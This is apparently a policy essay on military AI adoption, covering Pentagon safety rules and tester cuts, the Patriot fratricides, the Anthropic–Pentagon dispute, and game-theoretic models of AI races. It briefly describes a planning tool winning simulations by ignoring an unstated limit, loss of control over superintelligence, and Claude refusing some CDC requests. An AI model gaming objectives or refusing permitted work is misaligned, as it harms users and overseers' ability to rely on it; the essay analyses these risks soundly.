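- **Equipment inside the tank.** Most German tanks had radios, while many French ones had none. Many French turrets held only one man, who had to command, load and fire.
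- **Air power.** Germany had more modern aircraft over the battlefield and used them closely with its ground forces.
- **The plan.** France sent many of its best mobile units into Belgium and the Netherlands, while the main German attack came through the Ardennes, further south.
- **Experience.** German units had fought in Poland the previous autumn and had corrected some of their mistakes over the winter.

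Germany also spent far more on rearmament than France during the 1930s, and some of that money went into the aircraft and training that made its tanks more effective. Germany's victory in 1940 is therefore evidence that tank counts are a poor measure of military strength, but not that money is unimportant. An analyst today could make the same mistake by counting drones or AI chips but not the radios, data links and training that make them useful.

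The result also depends on when the comparison ends. In June 1940, Germany's lead in organising and using tanks had won the campaign in France and looked decisive, but it did not last long enough to win the war. By 1945, the Soviet Union and the United States had learned to fight with large armoured forces of their own and had built far more tanks.

### Ukraine and Russia since 2022

In 2021, the year before it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia had a military budget about ten times Ukraine's. In 2024 its budget was still more than twice as large, not counting foreign military aid to Ukraine. Yet Russia did not dominate drone warfare early in the war, which suggests that budgets alone don't decide who uses new technology best.

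Ukrainian units began with commercial quadcopters, often from volunteers, and used them to find targets and correct artillery fire. They then turned cheap racing drones into weapons that a pilot steers through a video headset. Small companies changed their designs after talking directly to the pilots. In 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems. It also developed a scheme that gave units points for confirmed hits, which they could exchange for more drones, so that supplies went to the units that used them well.

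Russia adapted as well. In 2024 it widely used drones steered through a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect, and Ukrainian units had to catch up. Russia also built factories for long-range attack drones based on an Iranian design, and by mid-2025 it was launching thousands of them a month. Ukraine's early skill had made up for much of the difference in money, but each innovation gave an advantage only until the other side copied or countered it. After that, the number of drones each side could produce mattered more.

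The war in Ukraine shows the effect of unequal national budgets more clearly than the effect of a military's capacity to adopt new technology. Ukraine received foreign money, intelligence and satellite communications. It was fighting for its survival and short of artillery shells, so its commanders had an unusually strong reason to try drones. Defenders could also use drones from prepared positions. A military with the same organisation but less outside help, or less need, might have adopted them more slowly.

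Russia also had outside help. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. Russia's results therefore depend partly on its partners, and China can learn from a war it is not fighting. This makes it hard to treat these states as separate cases, as QCA and most statistical methods do.

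The war in Ukraine is only partly a test of AI, because people steered most of the small drones by video link. AI had a narrower role, such as guiding a drone over the last few hundred metres if jamming cut the link. Ukraine mainly showed that it could learn quickly with cheap hardware. That ability should also help with AI, but a large AI system needs data and compute that a volunteer workshop cannot provide.

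### A more informative comparison

A better study would include perhaps 20 states, chosen for their differences rather than their success. It would need Russia, Ukraine, Israel, Turkey, India, Japan, South Korea and several European countries as well as the United States and China. Saudi Arabia would be useful because it spends heavily but has little military AI of its own. The middle powers may become more informative over the next few years. Chatham House (2026), a British foreign policy institute, argues that high defence spending and the boom in dual-use AI may give them a chance to catch up.

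With 20 states, the researchers would have to limit the number of conditions, because even four yes-or-no conditions produce 16 combinations. The four most useful would be investment, adoption capacity, access to advanced chips and binding restraint. Researchers should judge adoption capacity from what they can observe beforehand, such as promotion rules, training budgets and access to data. If they inferred it from good results, adoption capacity would explain those results by definition.

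Researchers also need to be careful when comparing how much countries restrain military AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that has mapped defence AI policies around the world, found that much of what exists is guidance or political signalling. A country with many ethical principles might therefore face fewer limits in practice than one with a single enforceable rule. Researchers should code each rule by whether officials can use it to stop a purchase or a deployment.

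The study's outcome measure should be what AI adds to a military's performance. In an exercise, two comparable teams could search for moving, camouflaged targets, one with AI and one without, while an opposing force jammed both. Observers would record each team's correct and false identifications and the time taken. They would then change the jamming or the camouflage and time each team's recovery. The difference between the teams would be a better measure of military AI than a count of patents, users or strikes.

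China, Russia and the United States are unlikely to share such results with one another. NATO members could compare theirs more easily, because they can use the same version of Maven. If countries with similar software but different budgets and training took part in the same exercises, AI quality would be nearly constant. Researchers could compare forces with similar training to see whether money made a difference, and forces with similar budgets to see whether training did. To study rivals outside the alliance, researchers would have to rely on evidence from wars, captured equipment and published accounts of exercises.

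The study period should begin in 2017, since the Belfer Center judges that AI was far from a strategic military priority before then. Researchers could record each state's investment, institutions and rules from 2017 to 2022 and measure performance from 2023, so that proposed causes come before their effects. They would need to measure performance again every two or three years until at least the early 2030s. A single measurement in June 1940 would have missed the recovery of Germany's enemies, and one in 2023 would have missed much of Russia's adaptation.

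## Whether safety rules slow a military down

Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy treats rules on testing and use as a cause of delay, and a military that fields a system a year late may face a rival that already has it. Supporters of the rules reply that failures cause longer delays than reviews do, because a force that stops trusting a weapon has to ground it, investigate it and retrain its crews. Both claims are about time, so evidence could in principle settle which is right.

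Suppose a rule delays a system by *D* months, a serious failure would put it out of use for *F* months, and the rule lowers the chance of such a failure by *r*. The rule saves time on average if

*r* × *F* > *D*.

A two-month review saves time on average if it prevents a twelve-month grounding more than one time in six. This calculation leaves out the people a failure might kill, and it counts a month of delay in peacetime the same as a month in a war.

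*D* is hard to measure because a rule that requires testing doesn't cause all the delay that follows a test. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that weapons programmes list problems discovered in testing among the causes of their delays. But if a test finds a bad sensor and engineers spend six months replacing it, the sensor caused most of that delay. The rule adds only the time spent on the test and on waiting for a test range or a signature.

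A good study would compare similar AI systems, some reviewed and some exempt, on when they were fielded and what faults troops later found. No public study has done this. The existing evidence is partial and covers how burdensome the rules are, what happened when the Pentagon cut them back, and the consequences of a few failures.

### How heavy the rules are

The Pentagon's main set of AI safety rules is called Responsible AI. It began with ethical principles in 2020, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 tasks, such as producing tools and guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how much of this work the department has done. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks were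 still incomplete in April. The department was by then reporting 378 uses of AI.

The three-person office is unlikely to be holding up the 378 projects, because it mostly writes guidance for the services to carry out rather than approving each project. The services followed that guidance unevenly in the cases GAO examined. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four replied that none of their project's requirements matched the principles of Responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Responsible AI requirements cannot be slowing the four projects that reported having none, though the ten projects were hand-picked and may not be typical of the other 368.

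There is some evidence that weak oversight also causes delays. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems in those months that working together would have helped to solve. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) recounts that the Air Force, for instance, had trouble finding out what others had already done while it was building its own system of AI governance. Nobody measured the time lost, and officials talking to auditors have a reason to blame the council's inactivity. The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to set out the council's role and to deal with the staff shortage.

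The 2022 plan presented Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption by giving users reasons to trust the systems. In GAO's reading, Hegseth's strategy instead defines it as using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. So a commander who is told that a system meets the department's standard for Responsible AI now learns less about whether it works.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, looks much more demanding because it calls for two rounds of approval by senior officials. Yet in 2019, about seven years after the rule took effect, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a report from the same year in which the Congressional Research Service also said it knew of none. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or officials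 had waived it for those that did.

Waiting for senior approval delayed no weapon in those seven years, though developers may have designed weapons to avoid the review. The Pentagon has not published how many weapons have gone through the review since 2019, how long a review takes or whether officials have ever refused a weapon. Neither critics who call the process slow nor defenders who call it quick have a public figure to cite.

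Vetting for Anthropic's top-secret facility clearance took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That wait came from a security rule, which protects secrets and has little to do with whether a model is reliable. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, so the vetting did not stop all use.

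### Cutting the testers

In May 2025 Hegseth cut back one possible source of delay, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the trials that establish whether weapons work in realistic conditions. He ordered it to go from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). At the time, 106 of those posts were filled. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that Hegseth justified the cuts by saying an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that hindered fielding the best systems quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year, about 0.03% of the fiscal 2026 defence budget.

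The office had 173 weapons programmes on its oversight list in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). That is fewer than two programmes per person with a civilian staff of 106, and nearly six with a staff of 30. The real ratios differ somewhat because the staff figures include administrators and leave out military officers. The remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. Stopping one support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

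The office later regained some staff. It issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, until a stopgap budget law paused layoffs across the government that November, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

The programs the Pentagon is rushing most get the least oversight. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a fast track for prototypes and weapons that are nearly ready. In February 2026 the Pentagon's testing office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Its staff worry that the services will use the fast track to avoid legally required tests.

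This comes close to the comparison that would settle the argument. If central oversight slows weapons down, the 95 or so efforts without it should reach troops sooner than the 15 with it, and with no more faults. But the office probably watches the larger and riskier programmes, which would take longer in any case. And the staff mainly fear "undocumented" shortfalls, meaning faults that nobody has written down. A programme that skips a test will have fewer recorded faults than one that takes it and fails, at least until troops use the weapon in combat.

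GAO argues that testers who join a programme early can help it deliver sooner, because they find problems while the design is still easy to change. That is plausible for AI software, which developers can alter in days. But it requires more testers at the start of a programme, and the Pentagon has been cutting testers.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait was tracking a British Tornado on its way back to base. The Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had only moments to decide. They believed the missile was heading for them and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

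A British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered threats from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery had no proper link to its headquarters because its communications equipment had not yet arrived. The Tornado's signal identifying it as friendly had probably failed.

According to Paul Scharre, commanders then had Patriot crews keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire without a further order. On 2 April a false missile track appeared on a battery's screens. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, and the system, which was still in automatic mode, fired at once. It hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

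In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the campaign and the Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Yet the system was largely automatic, its designers had expected heavy missile attacks, and its crews had learned to trust it. The panel also noted that the identification equipment had performed badly in exercises before the war and that nobody had properly fixed it.

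The Patriot case is only partly an argument for more testing. More tests would have helped with the overly broad missile description. But the exercises had already exposed the identification fault, one of the main ones, and no one had both the authority and the will to insist on a repair before the next war. The military needed a rule requiring someone to act on what the exercises found.

The case also supports the claim that failures slow a military down. Keeping launchers on standby slowed the response to real missiles, and crews had to accept this in the middle of a war because the system was not trusted enough beforehand. The length of the delay is unknown, and the Patriot stayed in service throughout. Its software followed fixed rules that engineers could read line by line. Faults are usually harder to find in a system that has learned from data, which makes testing more valuable but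 also slower.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Some safety rules come from suppliers. The Pentagon began using a version of Claude made for national security work in March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

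These limits existed only in the contract. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used its model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, the company argued that the lawmakers who wrote existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans.

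The Pentagon held that the military has to be free to use its software for anything the law allows, and that no supplier should be able to veto that use. Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026 extended this demand to every AI supplier through its "any lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company endangered national security and the second that it was essential to national security.

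Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

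The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and it has won in one and lost in the other. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for the company on almost every claim and found that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic had a back door into models already in use, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company this hostile to protect the integrity of its models.

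The worry about sabotage has some basis, because a supplier trains each new version of a model and the customer cannot fully inspect it. But it applies to every AI supplier. The judge also pointed out that the department kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, which would be unusual if it suspected the company of sabotage.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk to national security. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the same judges had declined in April to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case, partly because they did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during a war.

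Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and its request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not force the Pentagon to buy Claude again, since the California judge accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers.

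### Which cost more, the limits or the ban

The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, while US Central Command was still using Claude through Maven and Anthropic's usage policy still contained its two limits. The limits evidently did not delay the first day's strikes, because people were approving the strikes and the targets were abroad.

Neither limit is publicly known to have stopped a military operation, and Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular one. The government's lawyers pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, which has stricter built-in safeguards, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

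The Pentagon's better argument is that it may soon want AI models to control weapons without waiting for a person, and it does not want to ask a company's permission in the middle of a war. The two limits would then hinder the department, although it could avoid this by using another supplier's model for that task.

Removing Claude created extra work straight away. For about seven months, some of it during a war, engineers were replacing a model that worked. The 180 days ran out on 2 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that eight days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and Maven had switched months before. The department had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de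 IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story in Prensa Libre.

Michael says the change has "been great". He says Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and find Grok far faster than either. He also calls it a mistake to have depended on a single model, because any supplier can fall behind. He is right about that, but the Pentagon could have added ChatGPT and Grok without banning Claude. Michael is also an unreliable source on the results, since he negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo that justified excluding it.

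An unnamed official was less positive, telling Vincent that twenty minutes with Claude on a home computer achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's missing features more than its models, since users could not build AI agents on it or connect it to their email. If this experience is typical, the choice of model matters less than how well the department connects it to people's work, and the department spent months replacing Claude that it could have spent improving those connections.

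On this evidence, the ban has so far reduced capability more than the limits did. The difference may be small or temporary, because the replacements are strong models and nobody has published a comparison of Maven before and after the switch. The Pentagon could also have moved to a supplier without limits at less of a loss by letting the contract end and switching at its own pace, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another company. The California judge noted that in August the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas. Officials apparently thought they would lose something by cutting the company off completely.

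### Speed and checking in the Iran war

The strike figures from Iran give a rough idea of what limited the pace. US forces hit 1,000 or more targets on the first day. Going by the White House's total for the first 38 days, they then averaged around 325 a day, less than a third as many. The first-day total would have been hard to reach if approvals and checks had been the main constraint. More likely, planners had prepared the first day's targets well in advance, and later strikes depended on finding new ones and on the supply of aircraft and munitions.

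Maven also had spare capacity. The 5,000 targets a day in Katrina Manson's account are several times the number US forces struck even on the first day. When the software produces targets faster than the force can attack them, spending a few more minutes checking each one need not reduce the number of strikes.

Satellite images had contradicted the targeting database for years before the strike on the school in Minab. A rule requiring an analyst to compare every building on the target list with recent images might have caught the error, regardless of how much AI contributed to the strike.

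Suppose that checking a target takes an analyst ten minutes. A thousand targets would then need about 167 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. Buildings stay where they are, so analysts could do most of this before a war starts and repeat it as new images come in, with almost no delay on the day of a strike. But a mobile missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes. Requiring the same check for both would slow the military down where speed matters most, while requiring it only for buildings would take up some of the time of a few dozen analysts.

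## How the race frame changes the choice between speed and safety

Hegseth called testing rules "blockers", and he also wrote in the Department of War's January 2026 strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He reasoned that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins".

Most critics of the race frame accept that the United States and China are rivals. They argue that calling the rivalry a race exaggerates the harm from delay and understates the harm from accidents, so officials hurry when testing would serve them better. Defenders reply that the rivalry is real and that a military that falls behind may lose a war or tempt an enemy to start one.

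### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

Hegseth did not define "alignment". In AI research, the word refers to how well a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. If he meant this, he was accepting that forces will use some AI that does not reliably do what commanders want. For example, a planning tool might win simulated battles by ignoring a limit that its users thought too obvious to state.

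In office language, alignment means agreement between people or with a plan. Hegseth uses the word this way elsewhere in the strategy, where he calls his orders "aligned with America's AI Action Plan" and tells officials to make sure existing guidance "aligns" with them. On this reading, he was only telling units not to wait for every office to agree.

He may also have meant political values, since the strategy bans models with ideological "tuning". This reading fits least well, because he wants to remove such tuning and would hardly call its absence a risk.

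The surrounding sentences are about adoption rates and deployment speed, which slightly favours the office meaning, but people who draft an AI strategy would probably know the technical meaning. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy* cites the sentence as evidence that officials must put speed above everything else.

On any of these readings, Hegseth compared two risks for all uses of AI at once, without estimating either. He is probably right about a tool that drafts supply requests, because a clerk can correct its mistakes. Whether he is right about a weapon that picks its own targets depends on how often it errs and what a rival could do during the months of testing.

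### An illustration with two states

Suppose two equally strong states each choose between testing a new system fully and fielding it early. The numbers here are invented. If only one state fields early, it gains a lead worth 4 and the other loses 4 by trailing. Fielding early also costs a state 3 in accidents. Each cell gives State A's result, then State B's:

| | B tests fully | B fields early |
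|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |
| **A fields early** | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

If B tests, A does better by fielding early (a payoff of 1 instead of 0). If B fields early, A still does better by fielding early (−3 instead of −4). B faces the same payoffs, so both field early and get −3, although each would get 0 if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the loss from accidents rises to 5, a state that fields early against a state that tests gets 4 − 5 = −1, compared with 0 if it tests too. Against a state that fields early, it gets −5 by fielding early and −4 by testing. Testing is now each side's best choice whatever the other does, so neither needs a treaty to choose it.

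The gain from leading need not equal the loss from trailing. If a state gains 2 by leading, loses 6 by trailing and loses 4 from accidents, its best choice is to match its rival, so A tests if it expects B to test and hurries if it expects B to hurry. A false belief about the rival is then enough to make both sides field systems early.

The race frame works by changing the values and expectations officials have in mind. Suppose accidents do 5 units of harm and a lead is worth 4, but officials on both sides have come to think that leading gains them 6 and trailing loses them 6. Both will field systems early and end at −5. If only one side makes this mistake, it ends at −1 and the careful side at −4, so a state can suffer from its rival's exaggeration without sharing it.

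In his strategy, Hegseth told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". Falling behind does more harm in wartime, so he was asking them to give it as much weight in peacetime as they would in a war. The United States was at war with Iran seven weeks later, which gives his instruction some support, although Iran is not its rival in AI.

In the illustration, a state that tests loses its whole lead, which makes hurrying look more tempting than it often is. Many checks take too little time to use up the whole lead.

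### When falling behind is the real danger

If a lead is worth more than the accidents caused by rushing for it, officials who hurry are not making a mistake. The competition itself gives them a reason to hurry, and they will still have that reason if they stop calling it a race. To slow down, they would need an agreement that each side can verify.

Those who favor speed can point to China, where the PLA has sought AI for every domain of warfare and some of its strategists think falling behind could be fatal. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University wrote in 2016 that a military that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because it may not have time to do so in a war, according to *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of Chinese writing on the subject. France, for example, had no time to correct its mistakes in 1940.

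This is a good reason to avoid falling far behind. It is a weaker reason to cut testing, because a state can also speed up by buying more drones, sharing data or training more operators. The strategy also describes the United States as ahead, and Hegseth wants forces to "build on" that lead. A state that is ahead can give up some of its lead to make time for testing, but the choice is harder for a state that is level with its rivals.

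### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

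A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

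- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*.
- It now causes more disasters in the cases it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*). If this comes to 1 or more, they take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

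| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The danger is lower when there is less enmity between teams and when *μ* is higher, meaning that capability matters more than risk-taking. Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

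The surprising result is that a race is safest when teams do not know anyone's capability. When they know everyone's, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the runner-up, and a narrow lead leaves little room for them. Better intelligence about a rival may therefore fail to calm a race, especially between two countries whose best models are close in capability. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust.

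The race frame can raise the danger in this model in two ways. An official who regards any Chinese success as a catastrophe has a high *e*. An official who thinks the faster side will win believes, in effect, that *μ* is low and that cutting precautions will decide the outcome.

Military AI differs from the model most clearly in what the winner gets. In the model, the contest ends when one team builds a working AI, whereas Hegseth's race has no end point. A navy that gets a good targeting system a year late can still use it. Rivals that compete repeatedly can also reward each other's caution, which teams in a single race cannot do.

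In the model, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, but the Patriot failures of 2003 killed allied and American airmen. The side that fielded the system suffered from its faults and could learn from them. Safety is also not always a handicap, since a weapon that fails in combat gives no lead. Kempkey and colleagues think that wartime pressure to deploy unsafe AI depends on how much safety reduces performance and on how strongly armed forces prefer predictable systems.

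These differences mostly make military AI less dangerous than it is in the model. But a race without an end gives each side many chances to cut safety a little more, and a war can make a temporary lead permanent. The model would fit much better if someone built an AI so powerful that its owner could stop everyone else from catching up.

### Whether deregulation buys security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Peking University law professor Abiri (2025) criticizes the policy of winning first and regulating later, which the article calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that the policy makes sense only if a lead lasts, safety rules cause long delays, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

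A lead in AI may not last. Abiri notes that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted nearly twelve times as much private AI investment in 2024, yet Chinese models almost caught up in public rankings. Costs also fall quickly for latecomers. Training a model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

Abiri's best example on whether rules slow companies down is drug approval in the United States. The median review of a new drug took 26.6 months before a 1992 law let the regulator charge companies fees, and about 9.9 months after later reforms. British financial firms that tested products under the regulator's supervision got authorisation 40% faster than usual. Abiri also disputes the idea that Chinese companies race without rules. Baidu, for example, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months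 during a mandatory security assessment.

Abiri argues that deregulation weakens security. Without rules on labelling synthetic media or screening DNA orders, attackers can more easily spread disinformation or make a biological weapon. Competition to build very powerful AI also leaves less time to learn how to control it.

Abiri makes a good case against hoping for permanent dominance. But if rivals catch up within months, a state that slows down may fall behind within months. Trailing may still be dangerous even if fast diffusion makes a lead less valuable. Abiri could answer that a trailing state can catch up just as quickly, but it would still be at a disadvantage if a war started first.

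Most of the evidence on delay also comes from commercial industries. Drug reviews became faster partly because fees paid for more reviewers, whereas the Pentagon has been cutting its testers. Baidu's six-month wait would be a serious delay where leads last only a few months, although most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive and cites the American banking reforms of 2010, which raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. Many of the rules the article defends apply to online platforms and civilian labs, so keeping them would not make the Army test drones for longer.

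### Whether to race to superintelligence

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States could lose a race to build AI far more capable than people, that the race could cause a war, and that people could lose control of the AI.

AI is much harder to count than missiles, so each side might misjudge the balance of power or fear a sudden shift, which could lead to war. States that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would happen soon, because leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They worry more about a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

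A race increases the danger of losing control because careless development is faster than safe development. It also takes time and people away from safety research, discourages the two countries from doing that research together, and gives both a reason for secrecy.

Some people see the same danger as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that for this plan to work, China would have to let the United States win the race and then accept its terms, and the American government would have to care enough about safety to use its lead for that work. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares that much about safety.

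They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race, and they think the story of a race comes mainly from American sources, including technology companies that profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the belief spread in Washington that the first country to build human-level AI would dominate for good, and how this belief led officials to restrict China's access to chips.

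An obvious weakness is that a secret Chinese project might look the same from outside as no project. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to China's public behavior. They also treat Washington's repeated loosening of chip export controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced either.

A harder problem is that, as they point out, the least careful developer may determine the outcome for everyone. If so, one state's restraint would not prevent a disaster caused by another. They propose sharing safety methods even without a treaty, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A state could do this without slowing down. But AI safety methods are riskier to share than locks, because a technique that makes a model follow its owner's orders more reliably can also make it a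 better weapon.

The argument about racing to superintelligence is weakest when people apply it to military AI in general, because a state could refuse to join that race and still buy drones as fast as its factories can make them.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. It had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about mass-producing missiles. American intelligence officials projected in 1958 that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

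By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, intelligence officials had cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and the gap was in America's favour.

The mistaken belief in a missile gap helped win support for more missiles, but it was not the only cause of the build-up. The United States deployed most of its 1,000 Minuteman missiles after its officials knew that the gap did not exist. The fear also had some basis, since the Soviet Union built a very large missile force later in the 1960s.

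It is less clear that the scare made American weapons less safe. The Air Force built launch sites for its early Atlas missiles while engineers were still testing the design, and several Atlas missiles exploded in their silos in 1963 and 1964. These explosions look like a result of haste, but the Air Force had adopted this approach before Sputnik. Kennedy's government also made some of its weapons safer while it was expanding its missile force. In 1962, Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

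A similar mistake about AI could last longer, because satellites cannot photograph software.

### How American programmes look from China

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* offers some evidence that one side's programmes make the other more anxious. It covers 140 articles from China's largest academic database, published between 1988 and 2022, with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most authors worked at military institutes, universities and companies, and they included officers and defence engineers.

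Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. Interest was minimal until 2015, then rose quickly. In late 2014 the Pentagon had announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep its military edge through new technology such as AI. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The most cited article is about AlphaGo and its possible military uses.

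The writers mainly worry about falling further behind. Few discuss overtaking the United States, and many treat American programmes as models to copy. A small number urge caution, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA.

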